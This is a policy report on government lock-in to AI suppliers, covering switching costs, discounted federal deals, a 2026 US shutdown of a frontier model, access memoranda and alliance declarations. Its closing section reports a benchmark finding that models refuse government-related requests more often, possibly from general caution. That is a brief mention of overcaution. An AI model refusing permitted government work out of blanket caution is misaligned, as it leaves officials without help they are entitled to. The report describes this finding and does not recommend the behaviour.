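Through a programme called OneGov, the US General Services Administration (GSA) offers federal agencies AI models from competing suppliers at very low prices. In August 2025 it announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA 2025), and six days later it announced the same price for Claude. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini, and xAI charged 42 cents for Grok. Microsoft made its Copilot assistant free for up to a year for some government customers, according to Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts*.

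Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals* (2025) recounts that a rival, Ask Sage, filed a formal protest arguing that such platforms normally cost $20 to $35 per user per month. At $20, an agency with a thousand users would have paid $240,000 a year.

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the OneGov deals, and about 3.4 million people had access to the AI tools, according to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought the deals would lock agencies in more through habit than through technology, because most people keep what they have when switching is a nuisance. She said she would cry if she had to delete her own Claude account, which is full of projects. Some employees might keep using the tools even if agencies withdrew them. FedScoop cites a Thomson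 Reuters study in which 27 per cent of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

Tillipman predicted that agencies' bargaining power "will not survive renewal". The renewals came that autumn:

| Product | Price in 2025 | Price as of 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50 per cent off usage, until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40 per cent off usage, until January 2029 |
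| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency, until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency, until March 2027 |

OpenAI waived its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum spend, so an agency can leave without paying for unused tokens.

These are better terms than the simple model would predict. A supplier sure of its customers would not need to discount so heavily, and two competitors were still charging almost nothing. The increase in dollars is still large. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that its discounts will save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40 per cent discount, customers will pay about $1.5 billion for something federal agencies previously got for a dollar. The savings figure is a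 forecast, and the new discount also covers state and local governments. Federal civilian agencies' use of Claude had grown about twentyfold in a year.

A percentage discount also doesn't protect an agency if the company raises its list price. Usage charges make budgeting harder too. In FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026), the research firm Gartner warns that buyers struggle to predict these charges because suppliers explain poorly how they count tokens, and a Forrester analyst adds that a few heavy users can account for most of the bill.

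The clearest sign of lock-in came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. When the $1 deal with Anthropic was about to end, the department announced that it would temporarily buy more from the company without a competition, until it could hold one. It said only Claude could meet its needs because "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment". The needs it listed were chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis and administrative controls, which every large provider sells. In FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), Tillipman reads the notice as an apparent admission of dependence.

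Earlier in the year, after the administration banned Anthropic, the same department's Food and Drug Administration had started moving a different tool, its chatbot Elsa, from Claude to Google's Gemini. So the department could switch when the White House insisted, but when the choice was its own, it preferred to delay, as locked-in customers usually do.

All of these buyers are American. The American government is the providers' largest potential customer and also regulates them, so they have reasons unrelated to lock-in to offer it good terms. A ministry in another country lacks this leverage, so the terms of the OneGov renewals are probably the best it could get.

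### What cloud customers found when they tried to leave

Government offices have had longer to become locked in to cloud platforms than to AI models. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished investigating the cloud market in July 2025 and found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* summarises several obstacles it found to leaving them. The companies charged "egress fees" for moving data out, and their services did not work well with one another. Microsoft also licensed its business software in a way that limited customers' choice of cloud. TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* explains that this made the software more expensive to run on rival platforms.

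TechRadar reports that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers change provider in a year. This does not prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay. Asking customers helps only a little, because those who have never tried to leave may not know what would stop them. The CMA therefore said in *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* that it might give more weight to customers who had switched or considered switching.

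An earlier study by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, supports the lock-in explanation. *Cloud services market study final report* found that cloud companies competed mainly for customers moving to the cloud for the first time. Farrell and Klemperer's model predicts this, because a customer who already has a supplier is expensive to win.

The CMA's investigators had recommended that it consider giving Amazon and Microsoft a special legal status that would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments on fees and compatibility, and opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software (Kirkwood 2026, Tech Policy Press). Microsoft had already abolished the fees for customers leaving its cloud completely, and it then did the same for British customers who move a single service elsewhere, according to The Stack. Amazon made a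 similar change.

The European Union's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, lets a cloud company demand at most two months' notice from a departing customer. The company must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From January 2027 it may not charge for switching.

These rules would do less for a ministry that wants to change its AI model. A million pages of plain text take up a few gigabytes, which the ministry could move for less than a dollar at ten cents a gigabyte. Regulators cannot make a rival model respond to the ministry's existing instructions as the old one did. Other barriers to switching cloud providers apply more closely to AI. The law firm Mills & Reeve lists volume discounts and agreements to spend a fixed amount among the things that keep cloud customers from switching, and an AI provider can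 offer both. Microsoft's licensing also has an equivalent in AI, since a ministry that uses Copilot inside Word and Outlook may find it hard to drop the assistant without disrupting its other office software.

Some public bodies have left Microsoft's office software, the best-known being the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. In December 2025 its digital ministry said that nearly 80 per cent of workplaces outside the tax administration had moved to LibreOffice, a free alternative. The ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million that year. The move would pay for itself within a year on those figures, but they exclude the state's earlier spending and the working time officials lost learning the new programs. The remaining fifth of workplaces still needed Word or Excel, mostly because specialist programs depended on them.

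Denmark and France have so far announced more switches than they have completed. Denmark's digital ministry said in June 2025 that it would move its own staff to LibreOffice, and that it could go back if the change proved too complicated. In January 2026 the French government set out to replace Teams and Zoom with a state-built service by 2027. Since the June shutdown, France has also said it will replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier and is moving government departments off WhatsApp, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

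When Schleswig-Holstein changed its word processor, most officials could switch with some complaints. The expensive part was the software that other people had built on top of the old one, which kept a fifth of workplaces from switching. That fifth is probably the most useful guide to what changing AI supplier would cost a government.

### Why models may be easier to replace

Many engineers would say the comparison with cloud platforms overstates how hard it is to switch models. A cloud platform offers hundreds of services, each with its own commands, and a customer's programs may use dozens of them. A language model only takes in and returns text, and the leading models accept requests in similar formats and can all call outside tools, so a programmer may have to change only a few lines to try another one.

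A "gateway" makes changing models easier still. This program sits between the ministry's applications and several models, and sends each request to whichever model the ministry has chosen. The Center for Procurement Advocacy, an American industry group, proposes that federal agencies buy from platforms that offer many models, so that they remain free to switch. Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026) notes that the group's members include Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. An agency that took the advice would depend less on any one model maker and more on these companies, which sell such platforms.

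A gateway removes the cost of redirecting requests, but this is not the largest part of the switching cost. In the hypothetical agency, retraining, security approval and procurement account for $700,000 of the $976,000 total. A gateway that offers several approved models can also cut approval and procurement costs, but only if someone has completed the approval and procurement work beforehand.

Falling prices help every customer whose contract passes them on, but they can also make switching supplier less worthwhile. If both suppliers in the example halve their prices, the agency's yearly saving from switching also halves, to $300,000, and three years of savings are worth about $817,000 in present value. The cost of switching stays at $976,000 because it is mostly wages. An agency that would have gained by switching before the price cut therefore does better to stay, although staying with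 the more expensive supplier now costs it less than before.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The June shutdown looks like a natural test, because every customer lost Fable 5 at the same moment and without notice.

Most accounts come from software companies and programmers, and they describe a quick, uneventful recovery. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, still worked, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) noted two days later. Cosmic, which sells content-management software, had a system that could send customers' automated work to Opus 4.8 instead. One programmer describes the same switch in a blog post, *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and says that no projects stalled. The post dates the loss to six days after the programmer began using Fable 5 for real work, though the model had been public for only three. According to OutlierKit (2026), the programming assistant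 GitHub Copilot withdrew Fable 5 on the day of the order but kept its other Claude models.

The shutdown disrupted others more. Woodward and Rogoyski reported that some businesses had to stop mid-task. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, wrote that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it. Tom's Hardware says the shutdown halted government and private projects around the world, but names none. Defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find security flaws could fall back only on weaker Claude models.

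The episode provides little evidence about the cost of changing supplier, because hardly anyone had to. Customers who moved to Opus 4.8 kept the same provider, account and contract, and in most cases presumably the same security approval. Many had been using that model the week before. Three days is also too short for a government to build much on a new model or lose the ability to work without it.

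Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the American company Corridor, told The Verge that firms were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign companies that offer open-weight models. A government could not have signed so quickly. Even the Pentagon, which had strong reasons to hurry, gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Customers can keep using a model simply because it was the last one running, even when the alternative comes from the same company. When the shutdown ended, Cosmic switched Fable 5 back on immediately, but its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) said that any work it had rerouted would stay on Opus 4.8 unless customers moved it back themselves. Some of them probably never did.

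### Whether agents raise the cost

Agents will probably make switching harder, because they work in many steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. Suppose a new model behaves differently from the old one, in a way that matters, on 2 per cent of steps. If officials use it to write single letters, about one letter in fifty will be different. An agent that takes twenty steps to process a claim will handle about a third of claims differently, if the differences are independent of one another. Not all of these differences will be mistakes, so someone will have to check which ones are.

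Testing an agent also means checking how it reached its final answer. An agent might make the right decision on a housing claim after opening a medical file it should not have read. The security office approved a chat tool on the understanding that it only produced text, and now has to consider what the new model might do with access to the payment system.

If AI agents quadruple the hypothetical agency's rewriting and retesting costs, the total cost of switching rises from $976,000 to about $1.62 million. The saving from the cheaper supplier is worth $1.63 million, so the agency gains almost nothing by switching. If the switch is delayed by a year, it loses heavily.

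AI could also lower the cost of switching. Coding agents can rewrite instructions, adapt the surrounding programs and run thousands of test cases overnight, and they are improving. They help less with decisions that someone must take responsibility for. An official must still decide whether the new agent is fit to judge claims, and a court may later ask for the reasons behind that decision.

Most of the government agents described so far, such as Ukraine's, carry out fixed procedures, which are comparatively easy to test. Changing supplier will become harder once agents weigh evidence, especially in offices that have let their human caseworkers go. Those offices would have nobody to do the work during the changeover, and few people who could tell whether the replacement was doing it properly.

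An agency can pay much of the cost of switching in advance by signing a contract with a second provider, getting the service through security approval and keeping a tested version of each application ready for it. In the invented example, this costs $616,000, not counting agents, and the agency would have to spend most of that anyway if it ever switched. However, the agency has to run the tests again whenever either provider replaces its model, because a fallback that passed on last year's model may fail on the day of a payment run.

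## What governments are promised by AI companies and by Washington

A benefits agency with a tested fallback can survive losing its main model. Its government could also try to prevent the loss by getting the company or its home state to promise continued access. Since early 2025, AI companies have signed agreements with governments from Britain to Rwanda, and the United States has brought more than twenty countries into a partnership on AI supply chains. These agreements contain many plans for cooperation but almost nothing about what happens if a model becomes unavailable.

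### What the texts contain

Most of the agreements are memoranda of understanding, which state shared intentions and usually have no legal force. Britain has published three, all signed by its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the first, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to explore how AI could help citizens find government information and services online. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more ambitious, covering data centres and possible work on justice, defence and education, but it uses the word "may" five times to introduce what the two sides would do.

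DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific. It lasts 36 months, creates no financial commitments and requires a separate agreement before the two sides process personal data. It promises "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models for Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the memorandum names Google LLC of Mountain View, California, as the party, so the US government has authority over the company that made the promise.

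In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) published a similar memorandum with Anthropic. In it, Anthropic says it is committed to upholding Australia's laws and values and will follow the government's expectations for data centres. Neither side intends the document to have legal effect.

The table compares these four texts with five other arrangements. In the first four rows, "none" means the published text has no such term. The other five rows are based on announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI, so "not stated" means the announcement doesn't mention such a term, though the underlying contract may contain one.

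| Agreement | Legal force | Length | Price | Data terms | Continuity of service | Exit | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic | Voluntary, not binding | None | None | Privacy as a guiding principle | None | None | A way into public services |
| UK and OpenAI | Voluntary, not binding | None | None | None | None | None | Possible work across government and a possible role in data centre zones |
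| UK and Google DeepMind | Voluntary, not binding | 36 months | No financial commitments | UK data protection law; separate agreement for personal data | None | None | A chance to offer Gemini to departments and schools |
| Australia and Anthropic | No legal effect | None | None | None | None | None | Talks on energy and infrastructure, and a way into the public service |
| Rwanda and Anthropic | Memorandum | Three years | Includes usage credits and 2,000 licences | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Government developers and teachers trained on Claude |
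| Malta and OpenAI | Not stated | One year of ChatGPT Plus per person | Free to citizens; cost to the state not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Potentially a whole population of users |
| Greece and OpenAI | Memorandum | Pilot of one school year | Not stated | Product "supports GDPR compliance" | Not stated | Not stated | Teachers first, perhaps all schools later |
| Estonia and OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | More than 30,000 users in the first year |
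| Stargate UAE | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A large data centre, and Emirati investment in American ones |

Memoranda don't usually contain service guarantees. Governments buy models under separate contracts, where a ministry could negotiate notice periods or refunds. When DSIT announced its memorandum with OpenAI, officials were already using the company's GPT-4o model in Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to government consultations. Any protection Consult has against losing that model must come from the purchase contract, which the memorandum expressly does not affect. The empty columns are still informative because ministers and chief executives sign these memoranda in person, and a government that considered continued access a political question would have a reason to raise it there.

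Company announcements can also promise more than the agreements they describe. Anthropic (2026) says it will take part in joint safety and security evaluations with Australia's AI Safety Institute. It compares this to its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, which have included early access to models. The memorandum with Australia provides only for "technical exchanges and collaborations". An Australian minister who had read only the announcement might expect access to new models before their release, although neither document appears to promise this.

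The companies mostly get users. OpenAI (2026) gives a year of ChatGPT Plus, its paid consumer service, to Maltese citizens who complete a course developed by the University of Malta. After that year, people will lose a tool they have become used to unless they or the state pay for it. This resembles the one-dollar offers to American agencies, except that the customers are individual citizens.

In Greece, OpenAI (2025) began with teachers at selected upper-secondary schools and expects to expand across the education system if the pilot succeeds. The Onassis Foundation, a private charity, manages the project day-to-day, so the Greek state may learn less from it than if it ran the project itself. In Estonia, OpenAI (2026) is studying how the product affects the learning of 20,000 students with the University of Tartu and Stanford, so the country will at least find out whether it works.

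Stargate UAE is a much larger deal. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In return, the Emirates invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States. It is the only agreement in the table that OpenAI says it developed "in close coordination with the U.S. government".

It comes closest to the mutual dependence that Leicht recommends, because OpenAI and its partners would have expensive machines in the UAE. However, Emirati investment in American data centres also gives Washington leverage in a dispute. The announcement contains no American promise to keep the models available.

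### What Australia and Anthropic wanted

Governments rarely publish what they hoped to get from such a deal, but Australia had to under its freedom of information law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released its brief for ministers due to meet Amodei on 1 April 2026, with many passages blacked out.

Under "What we want", the brief lists three aims for ministers, which are to encourage Anthropic to invest in Australia in line with the national interest, to recognise the signing of the memorandum, and to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Under "What they want", it lists Amodei's wish to discuss his views on AI and opportunities for investment. The department blacked out a second item in that section.

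According to the brief, the prospect of cheap renewable energy drew Anthropic to Australia. At the time, the United States was the only country where the company was building its own data centres. Australia was therefore well placed to seek the kind of deal Leicht proposes. Yet the three aims don't cover continued access to Claude or its price.

Officials may have raised these subjects in the section on sensitivities, which the department withheld in full. They also had less reason to worry in April than they would have had in July. The brief compares the memorandum to a "head agreement", under which departments might later negotiate more detailed arrangements with Anthropic, for example on safety or the public service's use of AI. One of those could still include a guarantee of access, but by then Anthropic might already have chosen its sites, and Australia would have less to offer.

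One of Anthropic's concessions in the memorandum was to follow the government's expectations for data centres. This concession looks smaller in light of the released emails, which show that the department consulted the company while writing those expectations. After a meeting on 12 March, the department recorded a commitment to send Anthropic a draft. It published the final version on 23 March, nine days before the signing. Governments often consult companies about new rules, and the expectations may well be strict, but Anthropic's promise to follow them would mean more if the company had played no part in writing them.

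### Measures against lock-in

The clearest measure against lock-in is part of a project to build an assistant for GOV.UK, Britain's website for public services. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build the assistant, initially for people looking for work. Anthropic says its engineers will work alongside civil servants at the Government Digital Service so that the government can "independently maintain the system". This is a goal in a company announcement, and the earlier memorandum has no such term.

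If it succeeds, civil servants will be able to repair the application, rewrite its instructions and perhaps connect it to another company's model, but they will not be able to maintain Claude itself. The assistant also remembers earlier conversations, so that job seekers don't have to start again at each visit. Users can control what it remembers or opt out. To change supplier, a government would have to move those memories as well and check that the new model interpreted them correctly. Storing them on its own systems from the beginning would help.

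Anthropic has also promised Rwanda hands-on training for developers across government institutions, who will use Claude and its programming agent, Claude Code. The company says it wants teachers, health workers and officials to use AI "safely and independently". Yew and colleagues' test, applied here, is how much of this training would still be useful with another supplier's products. Someone who has learnt to describe a program clearly to one coding agent can probably do so with another. But the usage credits that come with the training cannot be used with another supplier, and neither can the AUD$3 million in credits that Anthropic gave to four Australian research institutions.

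Training can increase lock-in. OpenAI's education programme, which includes Estonia and Greece, offers teachers certificates based on ChatGPT. A ministry that pays its teachers to earn them will be reluctant to switch products.

The British and Australian texts also protect the governments by giving the companies no advantage in later purchases, and the Australian text leaves the government free to make similar arrangements with others. Britain has signed with three competing companies, which puts it in a better position if one raises its prices, but all three have to obey the same home government.

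### London and Brussels ask for access

Within weeks of Malta's deal, the June order cut off Britain's access, even though Britain had worked with Anthropic under a memorandum for sixteen months and was one of the few countries with early permission to evaluate Mythos. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore access. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption.

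This comes from one anonymous source, but events support it. The United States gave no ally a national exemption, and when it lifted the controls, it lifted them for everyone, as insiders had predicted. Britain had nothing in the memorandum to invoke, because Anthropic had not promised to keep its models available and could not have kept such a promise without breaking American law.

An exemption for Britain might not have restored the service, because Anthropic could not have distinguished users in Britain from users abroad who connected through a British server. It could have reopened access for a short list of known institutions, such as the National Health Service or the AI Security Institute. A request for named bodies would therefore have been easier to grant than one for the whole country, and American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in this way.

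The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Évian-les-Bains, France, that week. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the shutdown to the financial crisis of 2008 and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on one provider. The comparison is apt in one respect, because many banks in 2008 believed they had spread their risks and then found that they had all relied on the same few institutions. A government with contracts for three American models could find that its risks are similarly concentrated.

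If allied governments had a standing status as "trusted partners", they would not have to plead for access in each emergency. The Commerce Department used that phrase for the mostly American organisations it exempted on 26 June, so the G7 countries could reasonably ask to be included. But the American programme is a poor model. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, because it lets companies use the most advanced models before the public can, and reports confusion outside the administration about how the programme works. A finance ministry would struggle to plan around a status without knowing how to get it or who could take it away.

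The European Union negotiated with Washington too. *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, days before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. The article is inconsistent about whether ENISA already had access. It describes the two sides as still talking, but elsewhere lists ENISA and NATO among the institutions that lost existing access. After the order, Anthropic could no longer grant the EU's request, so the EU had to take it to the White House.

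It is hard to tell whether the talks achieved anything. The controls ended for everyone, not only Europeans, five days after the article appeared. Amodei had meanwhile met Trump at the G7 summit, and Trump later said he no longer considered Anthropic a threat to national security. Anthropic's diplomacy may have helped European users more than the EU's did.

Whether European governments would get access to Mythos was still unsettled in July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them pressing for access before the alliance met in Ankara, though Stanciuc expected the official agenda barely to mention the issue. By then, American agencies were testing the model for both cyber defence and espionage. This helps to explain Washington's caution, since an ally with the same model could find the same weaknesses in other countries' networks, including America's.

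### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies' goodwill to test new models before release. Leading developers have allowed this since 2023, but no law requires them to. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, as Politico first reported. The report appeared two days after Trump met Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, at the United Nations.

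A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received a model. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations and withheld it from the institute. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model for British testing.

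The security argument has some merit. A model that finds flaws in software will find them in American government software, and officials would want to fix those flaws before anyone abroad, even an ally, could look for them. A delay of a few days for that purpose would do Britain little harm. But only a test before release can change what the company releases. If the American review took up all the time before release, the institute would be studying products that British ministries were already using.

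Anthropic broke no written promise. Its memorandum with Britain says that the company and the institute will "continue their research collaboration", but does not mention access before release. Google DeepMind does promise priority access in its memorandum, and Politico did not name Google among the companies that received the request. If Washington had also asked Google, the company could have refused the institute access without breaching any obligation, because the memorandum is voluntary.

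Britain also had a technology agreement with the American government. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and Britain describes the two countries as each other's "most trusted security and defense partners" and commits them to advancing the partnership between their AI institutes. A request that companies withhold models from one of those institutes is hard to reconcile with these terms, but the memorandum gave Britain no procedure for complaining.

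On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, and that developers could again give the institute early access without displeasing Washington (Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) described the reversal as a big win for Britain, which planned to call next for international regulation.

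Neither government explained the change in these reports. Britain may have had more to offer than in June, when it was asking as a customer, along with every other country. The institute is, according to Bloomberg, the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and it gives American companies free testing. If that explains the change, a dependent state gains more from being useful to the companies and to Washington than from having a memorandum. The September request was also milder than the June order and easier to withdraw. It needed no licence requirement or published rule, so Britain had no legal decision to challenge.

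### What Pax Silica commits countries to

Pax Silica is an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began in December 2025, when the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the *Pax Silica Declaration*. The declaration contains the closest thing many allies have to an American promise of access. Its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of technologies shaping the AI economy. Elsewhere, the declaration encourages partnership in areas including frontier models.

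The declaration's pledge to "endeavour" is only a pledge to try. The declaration does not define a trusted partner or specify who decides whether someone is one. It has no deadlines, no body to hear complaints and no procedure for leaving. Most of it describes what the signatories believe, recognise, encourage or seek. The terms for allies are also vague, but they are more useful to Washington. Allies recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce one another's policies on sensitive technologies, which would include American export controls.

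Two further texts followed in 2026. In June the partnership produced a separate statement on AI, in which countries commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This is a real concession for a dependent state, even if nobody can enforce it, because regulating its own market is one of the few ways it can influence a foreign provider.

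The third text, the San Francisco Declaration of November, is mainly about keeping technology from the wrong people. Its signatories treat protecting supply chains as a "shared endeavour", in the words of Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

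Reports differ on how many countries have joined, partly because they count different documents:

- ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories of the original declaration by August 2026.
- IANS (2026), in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, gives 24 members in late June, after ten countries had joined in one week.
- Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.
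- The figure of 35, which Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, and several others report, belongs to the June statement on AI.
- Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, names them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

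The first two figures can both be right if one more country joined over the summer, though ITIF may instead have counted the EU or Taiwan. The best estimate for the original declaration is therefore about 25 countries. None of the ten countries in the November group is in the EU.

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, presents it as a coalition of countries that each contribute something the others need. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said that America's security was inseparable from its technological edge, and promised working groups built on each partner's expertise. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht gives a better argument for joining. He thinks that neither shared values nor strategic logic has kept alliances stable through changes of government, and that "hard leverage and mutual dependency" might. On this view, the declaration's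 non-binding status hardly matters, because Japan and South Korea will get access for as long as they make things America needs.

Bean also supports the initiative, but notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and find it odd that a coalition of America's partners leaves out Canada and Mexico.

The declaration's supporters have more trouble explaining the events of June. Britain, which had signed the declaration at its launch, asked for access six months later and did not get it. Ten more countries signed in the week of 22 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off. None of the founding members obtained an exemption, although several supply the chip industry. To be fair to Leicht, mutual dependence gives governments leverage slowly. No government would interrupt its chip exports over a two-week loss of an AI model, but one might threaten to if the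 loss lasted a year.

In August Washington told 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives, according to a leaked State Department letter described in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is the kind of demand on allied governments that was missing in June, though it covers membership of a partnership, not the use of a particular model. It matters most to countries that want American models for their best work and Chinese open-weight ones as a fallback. A cautious ministry might avoid downloading Chinese models too, even though that is different from joining a Chinese initiative.

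### What an enforceable guarantee would contain

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, advises middle powers to offer AI companies specialised capabilities in exchange for "guaranteed long-term access" to advanced models. A company cannot give that guarantee alone, so its home government would have to sign as well. Brookings points out that Washington imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chips for China in 2025 and later reversed it, so even a seller who wants to deliver may be unable to plan from one quarter to the next.

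Washington would also have to change its own rules. The June order required a licence, so the most direct protection is a licence granted in advance. It could cover named public bodies in the dependent state, such as its tax office and cyber security agency, and apply to both current and future models. The Commerce Department could write this into its regulations, but an act of Congress would be harder to undo, since the department can rescind its own regulations, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

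The guarantee would then have to define access. A provider could satisfy a promise of "advanced AI" with last year's model, or with a version that silently gives weaker answers on some subjects. A useful clause would entitle the dependent state to the same version as comparable American agencies, within a fixed number of days, and require notice of any change in the model's behaviour. It would have to explicitly cover restricted models like Mythos, because a promise about publicly available products would not include them. It would also need to cap the price, since a tenfold increase would have much the same effect as closing the account.

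No American government would sign such an agreement without an exception for emergencies, and the agreement's value would depend on how that exception was worded. It could require Washington to give written reasons, set an end date and treat American and allied bodies that do the same work equally. Under such a clause, Washington could still have had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off on 12 June, but it would have broken the agreement two weeks later when it restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first.

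Except in emergencies, the agreement could require a notice period. For a large administration, 180 days would be reasonable, which is the period the Pentagon set for removing Anthropic's products. During that time the provider would keep the old version running and hand over chat histories, stored documents and anything else the ministry needs to test a replacement.

The hardest part is the penalty. Ordinary contracts tend to offer a refund, which is far too small. The hypothetical benefits agency pays its provider $2 million a year, so a refund of eighteen days' fees would be about $99,000, while a cutoff is assumed to cost the agency $3 million. The provider is unlikely to agree to cover the difference when its own government may cause the loss. That government could agree to pay compensation set by an independent arbitrator, but it could still refuse to pay.

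A stronger remedy would be to keep a copy of the model's weights in the dependent state, under joint control, and release it to the government if the service stopped without a valid reason. The copy would become outdated, but it would cover routine work while the government looked for a replacement. Providers would resist because a stolen copy could destroy much of their business. Washington would also have to license the export of the weights, which are what its law controls most clearly. Storing an older model might be an acceptable compromise.

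If neither side will accept that, the dependent state needs something it can withhold, such as the permits and electricity for a data centre the provider relies on. The Emirates could ask for terms like these, and so could Australia while Anthropic is still choosing where to build. Rwanda has much less to bargain with and would probably have to negotiate as part of a larger group.

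## Whether AI models carry their makers' values into government work

Even an enforceable guarantee of access would not cover what the model writes. GPT-4, for example, described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. The South Korean government denies that there is a dispute, and according to Yew and colleagues, the answer spurred Korean efforts to develop national models. OpenAI had probably given the islets no thought, and a foreign encyclopedia might give a similar answer, but in Seoul it looks like taking Japan's side.

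A model's slant can come from the provider, which trains it and writes rules for its behaviour; from the provider's home state, which can demand changes; or from the ministry using it, which can add its own instructions. A slant can also arise by accident from the model's training text or from how it handles long documents. An accidental slant can harm a claimant as much as a deliberate one, but a slant gives someone power only if they can direct it.

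### How a provider shapes its model

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. In post-training, the company uses examples and ratings to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

The big American providers publish the rules they train their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of whoever builds the application, then the user's. A ministry that builds an application on OpenAI's models can therefore override its officials' instructions but not OpenAI's rules.

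Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, *PowerBench*, 2026). Most democratic governments would agree with both rules, but the company's training determines how a model applies them to, say, a draft emergency law. *PowerBench* tested 24 models with requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others. The models refused more often when the request concerned government than in the average setting. They showed a similar but less certain tendency on comparable requests that shifted no power, so part of the difference may be general caution about government.

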